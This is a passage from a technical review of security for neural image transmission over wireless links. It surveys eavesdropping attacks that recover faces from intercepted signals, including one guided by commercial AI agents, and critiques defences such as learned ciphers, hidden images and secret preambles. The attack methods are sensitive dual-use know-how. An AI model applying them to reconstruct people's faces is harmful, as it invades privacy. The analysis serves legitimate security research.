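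*Modular Neural Wiretap Codes for Fading Channels* (2024) applies the two-layer design to channels whose strength varies. Rana and Chou suggest handling uncertainty by designing the reliability layer for Bob's worst expected channel and the secrecy layer for Eve's best. This works only if Alice can put an upper bound on how good Eve's channel might be.

### Neural and coset coding together

In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues combined a neural encoder with coset coding, the classical method in which each message has a set of codewords and the sender picks one at random. Their encoder takes k message bits and r private random bits and produces n binary symbols. They argue that earlier designs underestimated leakage by training against one fixed decoder for the eavesdropper.

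Their most useful contribution is an upper bound based on the identity above:

I(M; Z) ≤ C_E − H(R) + (average cross-entropy of a network that recovers R from M and Z)

C_E is the most information that any code with the same number of codewords could deliver to Eve, and H(R) is the number of random bits. The network receives the message and estimates the random bits. If its estimates are poor, the bound rises, so poor training makes the code look less secure than it is, whereas poor training of a decoder for Eve or of MINE makes it look more secure.

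C_E makes the bound hard to calculate for useful codes. Zhang and colleagues checked it on a code with two message bits, one random bit and five symbols. Even for a code this small, there are over ten million ways to choose the eight codewords from the 32 possible strings. The bound was close to the true leakage when Eve's SNR was high. CLUB was closer at low SNR, but at high SNR it exceeded the largest possible leakage.

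The evidence for longer codes again comes from trained decoders. In image tests with six message bits, three random bits and 64 symbols per block, Eve recovered little recognisable content at an SNR of −3 dB. Her decoder was a network retrained at each SNR to approximate the best decoder, although Zhang and colleagues call it optimal. With only 512 codewords per block, they could have calculated the best block decoder directly.

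They also consider an Eve who can use only an exact copy of Bob's decoder. This is a weaker test, because an Eve who has extracted the decoder could study which signals it assigns to each message and build a version suited to her own noise.

Sharing a secret key with Alice would remove Bob's need for a better channel than Eve's. Mohammed and Saha (2020), in *Learning Secured Modulation With Deep Adversarial Neural Networks*, criticise an earlier keyless design because Eve can decode the message if she is as capable as Bob. In their design, Alice and Bob share a key and learn encryption and modulation together, while Eve trains the same kind of network on the same data without the key. Defeating that network does not show that the learned cipher would resist a skilled codebreaker. A link that carries bits can avoid this risk by encrypting them with a standard cipher before they enter the learned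 encoder.

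## How much can an eavesdropper recover from images sent by a neural encoder?

Eavesdroppers can often recover a recognisable picture from a DeepJSCC transmission, even without the receiver's decoder. Researchers have simulated this with faces since 2023, and in December 2025 Chi and colleagues did it with real radios and small test images. Several protections stopped the eavesdroppers their designers tested them against, but few of those tests let the eavesdropper adapt.

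### Why DeepJSCC exposes images

DeepJSCC sends similar images as similar sets of symbols, so a small error in the received symbols causes only a small error in the picture. Picture quality therefore declines gradually as noise increases, which helps eavesdroppers as well as the intended receiver. An eavesdropper whose SNR is too low to recover anything from a conventional link can still get a degraded picture from a DeepJSCC link. Chi and colleagues add that training for noisy channels also helps an eavesdropper with poor reception.

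Standard encryption works on bits, which DeepJSCC doesn't send, and it tolerates errors poorly. In the simplest mode of AES, a standard cipher, one wrong bit in a received 128-bit block ruins the whole block after decryption. A conventional link avoids this by correcting errors before it decrypts, but DeepJSCC's symbols all arrive slightly wrong. Tung and Gündüz (2022) explain in *Deep Joint Source-Channel and Encryption Coding* that the close relation between image and symbols lets quality decline gradually as the channel worsens, but also exposes the image to eavesdroppers.

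*The Model Inversion Eavesdropping Attack in Semantic Communication Systems* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) also argues that the redundant bits in conventional links provide some privacy. This argument is weak because the redundancy of a published code also helps any eavesdropper who knows the code.

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of an image is 10 log₁₀(255²/MSE) for pixel values from 0 to 255, where MSE is the mean squared error. At 30 dB, a typical pixel is wrong by about 8 levels, which is hard to notice. At 20 dB the error is about 26 levels, and at 12 dB it is 64, about the same as if the whole image were replaced with uniform grey.

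### Working back from symbols to an image

If Eve has the encoder, she can use model inversion to search for an image that would have produced the symbols she received. Chen and colleagues introduced this attack on DeepJSCC in 2023. It minimises

‖y_e − f(x)‖² + λT(x)

Here y_e is the list of symbols Eve received, f is the encoder, x is the candidate image, and T(x) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Eve starts with a blank image and adjusts its pixels by gradient descent.

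Eve needs the second term because the encoder compresses the image. In several later studies, it sends one complex symbol (two real numbers) for every twelve pixel values. Eve then has six unknowns for each real number she receives, so many images fit the received signal equally well, and the second term favours smooth ones.

If Eve can only feed images into the encoder and record the symbols it produces, she trains an inverse network on these pairs. The network can then turn newly intercepted symbols into an image in one pass. Chen and colleagues used a small network with one upsampling layer and two convolutional layers.

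They simulated both attacks on 180×180-pixel photographs of faces, over channels with noise but no fading. The table gives average PSNRs for a link designed for an SNR of 20 dB, on which Bob obtained a PSNR of 33.28 dB.

| Eve's SNR | Search with known encoder | Inverse network trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 18.58 dB | 22.85 dB |
| 10 dB | 20.56 dB | 24.33 dB |
| 20 dB | 20.84 dB | 24.41 dB |

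Making the noise on the eavesdropper's channel a hundred times weaker improved the recovered images by only about 2 dB. A noisy channel therefore gave little protection, and even the worst images were recognisable.

The inverse network did better than the search, although its user knew less about the encoder. The network had learned from its training what faces look like, while the search relied only on smoothness. An eavesdropper with the encoder could also train an inverse network by running the encoder on thousands of faces, so the table compares two methods rather than two levels of knowledge.

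Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Secure Semantic Communications in the Presence of Intelligent Eavesdroppers*, gave the search the same kind of knowledge. They used a generator G, a network that turns a list of random numbers s into a realistic face. Eve searches for the list that minimises

(1/2σ²) ‖y_e − F(G(s))‖² + ½‖s‖²

where F is the encoder followed by Eve's channel and σ² is her noise power. Every candidate is now a face, and the second term keeps s close to the values for which the generator was trained. For an Eve with input-output pairs, they trained an inverse network to produce s and a second list that controls fine texture.

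The DeepJSCC link was trained on 28,000 faces, and the attacks were tested on other faces. At an SNR of 5 dB, a face-recognition system matched over 80% of the images recovered by the plain search to the right person, and 100% of those recovered by the plain inverse network and by both methods that used a generator. Fading made little difference, but Eve knew her channel exactly. The inverse network apparently needed only 100 queries to the encoder.

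Links that aren't designed to rebuild the image face the same attack. *Diffusion-aided Task-oriented Semantic Communications with Model Inversion Attack* (2025) considers an eavesdropper who queries a transmitter, trains an inverse network offline and applies it to intercepted features that the sender meant only for a particular task.

### Eavesdropping with real radios

Chi and colleagues tested whether such attacks work over a real channel. They used three USRP X310 software-defined radios in an office, as sender, receiver and eavesdropper, at 2.4 GHz with a bandwidth of 5 MHz. In one layout, the eavesdropper had a direct path to the sender and a better channel than the receiver. In the other, obstacles blocked the direct path, and the eavesdropper's channel was worse than the receiver's. The experiments, including recording the training data, took over 40 hours.

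They sent small images from three public datasets: photographs from CIFAR-10 (32 by 32 pixels), handwritten digits from MNIST (28 by 28) and photographs from Tiny ImageNet (64 by 64). When Eve had to train a decoder, she used different images, from CIFAR-100 for both photograph datasets and from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, for the digits.

| What Eve has | How she decodes | Result with a direct path |
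|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder | Runs the decoder | Best images on all three datasets |
| Decoder only | Runs the decoder | Same procedure, so the same result |
| Encoder only | Trains a decoder through the encoder and a simulated channel | About as good on CIFAR-10, much worse on MNIST |
| A transmitter she has bought | Sends known images through it, records them and trains a decoder of a common design | Worked on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, failed on Tiny ImageNet |

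The attacks still worked at an SNR of 10 dB, except on Tiny ImageNet. Blocking the direct path made them only slightly less effective. Eve estimated her channel from the preamble, so the attacks do not need the perfect channel knowledge that earlier simulations assumed.

Chi and colleagues attribute the failure on Tiny ImageNet to overfitting. Eve's training images were also half the width and height of the images she was trying to recover. A larger and better-matched training set might have worked, so the failure doesn't show that larger images are safe. The training data probably also explains the MNIST result, since images of clothing are a poor guide to handwritten digits.

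These tests confirm the threat for small pictures and stationary radios. The results for detailed faces still come from simulation.

### An eavesdropper directed by language models

In May 2026, the group behind the 2025 face attacks simulated an eavesdropper who has the encoder but no measurement of her channel. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Eavesdroppers Reason*, gave the sender and Eve two antennas each. The channel is then a matrix G of four complex numbers, which stays the same while the image is sent. Eve knows only the distribution these numbers come from, so she has to search for the image and the channel together by minimising

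Σ_t ‖G s_t(x) − r_t‖² + λT(x)

where s_t(x) is what the sender would transmit at time t for image x, and r_t is what Eve received. Four extra unknowns are few compared with the number of pixels. The difficulty is that G multiplies the symbols, so an error in one can partly compensate for an error in the other, and an ordinary search often settles on a bad combination.

Tang and colleagues divide the work among three software agents built on commercial AI models:

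- The optimisation agent runs the search in short bursts of 20 to 80 steps. After each burst it can continue, switch between adjusting the image and adjusting the channel, return to an earlier checkpoint or start again. Claude Sonnet 4.6 makes these choices.
- The perception agent judges the intermediate images. It combines automatic quality scores with a report from Gemini 2.5 Flash on whether the picture contains one complete face and has obvious defects.
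- The refinement agent has a promising image described in words, then gives the image and description to an image generator, Nano Banana 2, with instructions to restore the picture without adding details. The optimisation agent then checks the result against the intercepted signal.

The three-agent attack succeeded for more than 75% of faces at an SNR of 5 dB or more, and for 30% to 50% at 0 dB. Measuring the channel hardly improved these results. The plain search succeeded for close to 0% of faces at 0 dB, even with perfect knowledge of the channel.

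Tang and colleagues also tested the image generator without the agents' control loop, but with the channel known. At 10 dB and above, the full attack's success rate was at most 10% higher than this version's. Much of the improvement over the plain search therefore seems to come from the image generator, while the control loop makes up for not knowing the channel. If the link uses a public preamble, Eve could measure her channel, as in Chi and colleagues' tests, so being able to attack without that measurement matters most when the sender keeps the preamble secret.

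### Recovered faces and invented faces

In both studies, Tang and colleagues judge success with ArcFace, a neural network that converts each face into a list of numbers and measures how similar two lists are. This can reveal a leak that PSNR misses. In the 2025 study, at an SNR of 0 dB, the plain search produced images with a PSNR of only about 15 dB without fading and about 10 dB with it. But at an SNR of 5 dB, ArcFace recognised most of the people in the search's blurred and distorted images.

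The success rate depends on the similarity threshold. The 2026 study counts a recovered face as a success if its similarity to the original exceeds 0.7. *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Communication over Wiretap Channels with Learnable Differential Privacy* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats two faces as belonging to different people only if their similarity is below 0.31. A recovered face with a similarity of 0.5 would be a failed attack under the first rule and a leak under the second.

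Image generators produce a sharp, plausible face even when the intercepted signal carries little information about the person. In Tang and colleagues' 2026 examples, the generator without the control loop made clean pictures, but often of a different person from the one in the original. A quality score that doesn't compare the picture with the original would rate it highly.

The full attack guards against this by encoding the generated face again and discarding it if the result differs too much from the intercepted signal. This catches invented details that would have changed the transmitted symbols, but not details that the encoder leaves out, because faces that differ only in those details produce the same symbols.

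Researchers can measure ArcFace similarity because they have the original images. A real eavesdropper doesn't have them, so she can't tell which of the convincing faces she has reconstructed show the right person. Even if her attack succeeds 75% of the time, she could identify the wrong person in many of the remaining cases.

### Training the encoder to withhold the image

One protection changes the training goal so that the encoder helps Bob and hinders Eve. Han, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Noise Aided Secure Image Transmission over MIMO Fading Channels*, minimise

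L = L_Bob − λL_Eve

where each term is the mean squared error of a rebuilt image and λ sets the weight of secrecy. A neural network adds learned disturbances to the encoder's internal features, based on the image and on Bob's channel. The system also aims its antennas to favour Bob. In the simulation, Eve combines her antenna signals in the best linear way and has an exact copy of Bob's decoder.

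Han and colleagues describe this as a worst case, but their training goal rewards misleading one particular decoder. In this it resembles the goal that Fritschek and colleagues rejected for wiretap codes. For example, if Bob's decoder gave Eve a photographic negative, the image would count as well hidden, although anyone could invert the negative. A fair test would let Eve train her own decoder on the signals she receives.

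Like wiretap codes, many protections of this type need Eve to have a worse channel than Bob. Zhang and colleagues trained their neural coset code with a moderate SNR for Bob and a poor one for Eve, then kept the network fixed when they tested other SNRs. If Eve moved closer to the sender, her channel would no longer match the training conditions. A related method makes decoding fail on any channel worse than those used in training. Tang and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that Bob also loses the picture if his own channel becomes that poor.

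Sometimes the sender needs to hide only part of an image. *Secure Communications, Sensing, and Computing Towards Next-Generation Networks* (2026) gives the example of sending a portrait while concealing eye colour, hairstyle or gender. Chen and colleagues designed a method for this in 2025, for cases where Eve's channel is about as good as Bob's. Their method converts a face into separate codes for features such as the eyes and mouth, and adds learned noise to the private ones. Bob has a network that removes the noise.

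Chen and colleagues model the noise on differential privacy, which adds enough randomness to limit what anyone can infer. But a true differential-privacy guarantee holds under any later processing of the data, and if Bob's network can remove the noise, so can anyone with a copy of that network. They say that their method needs no key exchange, but Bob needs the trained network and must know which codes are private, so these serve as the key. Their better-informed Eve knows the network's design but not its weights or the positions of the private codes. If she obtained both, she could decode as Bob does.

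### Encrypting the symbols

Tung and Gündüz developed a form of encryption that tolerates noise. They round each of the encoder's outputs to one of 16 levels, encrypt it as a whole number from 0 to 4092, and send that number as one point in a grid of 4,096. Bob's public key consists of two matrices, A and B = U − AS, where S is his secret key and U contains small random numbers. To encrypt a list of levels z, Alice draws small random lists e₁, e₂ and e₃ and calculates, modulo 4093,

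c = Bᵀe₁ + e₃ + z

d = Aᵀe₁ + e₂

Bob then calculates

c + Sᵀd = z + Uᵀe₁ + Sᵀe₂ + e₃

He gets z plus some random errors. Noise on the transmitted c adds to these errors, and the decoder learns to tolerate the total, so quality still declines gradually as the noise increases. However, with the published settings, the encryption alone produces errors with a standard deviation of about 245, almost as large as the gap of 256 between levels.

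The security goal is that if Eve picks two images and Alice encrypts one of them, Eve cannot tell which with any realistic amount of computation. To test the scheme, Tung and Gündüz gave Eve the encoder, the public key, the training images and noise-free copies of c, and trained a neural network to recover the images from c. On CIFAR-10, Bob's images had a PSNR of 25.95 dB at an SNR of 10 dB. Eve's had a PSNR of 12.29 dB, slightly below the 12.42 dB she would have got by guessing the average pixel value every time.

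A neural network's failure to recover the images is weak evidence of security, because cryptanalysts would use algorithms designed for this kind of cipher. The protection depends on how hard it is to find S from A and B, a form of the "learning with errors" problem. Tung and Gündüz cite an estimate that an attack would take 2⁴² seconds, or about 140,000 years, but an attacker could split the work across many computers. Their matrices have a dimension of 192, whereas the smallest version of ML-KEM, a current encryption standard based on a related problem, uses 512.

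The random lists are a more immediate weakness. To avoid sending d, Tung and Gündüz let Alice and Bob generate e₁, e₂ and e₃ from a shared seed, which they describe as public. They say the scheme is secure even if Eve has the seed. But Eve also has B, so she could subtract Bᵀe₁ + e₃ from c to obtain z exactly, without the secret key. Eve's neural network didn't learn this calculation.

Keeping the seed secret and using fresh random numbers for every image would fix the problem. Bᵀe₁ + e₃ would then act as a secret mask that Bob could also calculate and subtract, leaving only the channel noise. But this would make the scheme an ordinary shared-key cipher. To keep it a public-key scheme, Alice would have to choose the random lists privately and send d as well. For a CIFAR-10 image of 512 symbols, d adds 192 numbers, which must all arrive without errors.

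If Eve steals the secret key, she can read everything sent with it, but the operator can replace the key. *Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding for Semantic Communications* (2022) notes that new keys don't require retraining the networks. This is an advantage over protections whose secret is a trained network.

In 2023, Chen and colleagues proposed a method that needs fewer resources. Alice shuffles the rows of the encoder's output and swaps some of them with rows from another image. She then sends Bob an encrypted message specifying the shuffle and swap. The quality of Eve's reconstructed images fell to between 7 and 13 dB. When Alice only shuffled the rows, the inverse network still recovered recognisable faces in some cases.

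Shuffling leaves the content of each row intact, so Eve could try to put the rows back in order by matching those that fit together. If she learned the limited set of shuffles and swaps that Alice and Bob share, she could also try each one. Chen and colleagues tested neither attack. Tung and Gündüz say other schemes based on randomisation and permutation are vulnerable to an attacker who can encrypt chosen images and compare the results.

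### Hiding one image in another

A distorted picture tells Eve that the sender is protecting something. In their 2025 study, Tang and colleagues let her recover a harmless "host" image while the signal also carries a private one. The encoder converts both images to symbols, z_h for the host and z_p for the private image. An invertible neural network then mixes them in eight blocks, each of which calculates

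z_h′ = z_h + Φ(z_p)

z_p′ = z_p ⊙ exp(ρ(z_h′)) + η(z_h′)

where Φ, ρ and η are small networks and ⊙ multiplies the lists element by element. Given both outputs, Bob could reverse each step exactly. Alice sends only the final z_h′, so Bob replaces the missing z_p′ with a fixed or random list, and training makes this replacement work. Training also keeps the transmitted signal close to that of the host image alone. The private image therefore takes no extra symbols.

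Tang and colleagues tested this with an SNR of 20 dB for Eve. She recovered the host image at 32.85 dB with Bob's ordinary image decoder and at 27.50 dB with an inverse network. Compared with the private images, however, her images scored only about 9 dB, and ArcFace's success rate in matching them to the right person fell from over 80% to 0%. Without fading, hiding the second image lowered the quality of Bob's host image by less than 1 dB.

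The 0% figure applies when Eve doesn't have the mixing network. That network is the only secret, and it is the same for every image. If Eve copied it, she could extract private images as Bob does, and the operator would have to train a new network.

Eve might not need a copy of Bob's network. His network extracts the private image from the noisy signal alone, so anyone with an equally good channel receives enough information to recover it. If Eve bought a transmitter, she could feed in pairs of host and private images, record the signals and train her own network to recover the private image. Tang and colleagues let two of their eavesdroppers observe the mixed signals and train on them, but they describe the goal only as recovering "the original image", and the results match the host image. An attack trained specifically to recover private images would be a stronger test, and it may not need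 much data, since 1,000 images were enough to train the mixing network.

*SemSteDiff* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2025) uses a different secret for each image. An AI model writes a caption for the secret picture, such as "an Eiffel Tower", and this caption is the private key. A language model then writes a related but misleading caption, such as "a tree", as the public key. A diffusion model uses the private key to convert the picture to noise and the public key to turn that noise into a new picture. Bob reverses the process with both keys.

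The generated pictures are hard to recognise as disguises. A detector classified them correctly 52% of the time, close to chance, compared with 95% for an older method that edits an existing image. But the original image loses much of its quality. At an SNR of 10 dB, the best link's PSNR fell from 36.32 to 21.94 dB, and its mean squared error increased about 23 times.

The private key also adds little by this measure. On another link at 10 dB, Bob's images scored 21.20 dB with the key and 18.10 dB without it, although the versions without it usually showed the wrong subject. Gao and colleagues tested eavesdroppers with a wrong private caption or none. An Eve who expected pictures of landmarks could try "an Eiffel Tower" and a few hundred other captions and keep the most convincing result. Alice must also send Bob each private caption over a secure channel, and the caption already reveals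 much of what the picture shows.

### A secret preamble

Chi and colleagues protect the link by multiplying the preamble's known value on each subcarrier k by a secret complex number V[k]. Eve uses the preamble to measure her channel and expects the standard values, so if the true channel is H[k], she measures H[k]V[k]. When she corrects the data with this estimate, she gets X[k]/V[k] instead of the transmitted symbol X[k]. A V[k] of 2j, for example, halves each symbol and rotates it by 90 degrees. Bob knows V, so he estimates his channel correctly.

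V is a list of complex numbers chosen by gradient descent to maximise the error of an Eve who has Bob's decoder. The magnitude of each V[k] stays between 0.5 and 2, and its phase between 0 and 3.14 radians. Alice and Bob share a codebook of eight such lists and a random seed that determines which one they use. Computing each list took less than a minute, and the method adds no processing during transmission.

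Chi and colleagues tested the protection on the same three radios. With a direct path, all of Eve's images fell below 15 dB, even when she had both networks and a better channel than Bob. The gap between Bob's and Eve's images reached 29 dB, so her squared error was up to about 800 times his. When the link sent images for classification, Eve's accuracy fell to roughly the 10% expected from guessing. The largest gap was on MNIST, where Bob classified 98.4% of digits correctly and Eve 7.2%. Bob's results barely changed, apart from a slight loss at low SNR on two datasets when obstacles blocked the direct path.

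An Eve who trained on recordings from a purchased transmitter did somewhat better than the others, because her recordings contained the altered preamble. Chi and colleagues found that she could learn to compensate for a single fixed V. Using four lists made this much harder, and using eight added little. But she trained one decoder on all the recordings. A stationary Eve would see eight distinct versions of the channel, so she could instead sort the recordings by their apparent channel and train a decoder for each group. If she obtained the codebook, she could decode every packet in eight ways and keep the clear picture.

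Eve may also be able to ignore the altered part of the preamble. The preamble begins with ten copies of a 16-sample sequence, which Chi and colleagues leave unchanged so that receivers can still detect packets. Because this signal repeats every 16 samples, it occupies every fourth of the 64 subcarriers. Eve could measure her true channel on those subcarriers and interpolate between them. They would be about 0.3 MHz apart in these tests, and an indoor channel usually changes little over that range. She could also use the four pilots in each data symbol, which are unchanged too. Or she could estimate the channel from the data, as Tang and colleagues' three agents do, although this link has many more channel values to find. None of the eavesdroppers in Chi and colleagues' tests tried these methods.

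Larger codebooks would not stop Eve if she measured her channel in another way, because the data symbols are unprotected. Alice and Bob could instead use their shared seed to generate a fresh secret mask for the data, as in the corrected version of Tung and Gündüz's cipher. They would have to round the symbols to fixed levels, but Eve could not read the image even if she knew her channel perfectly.
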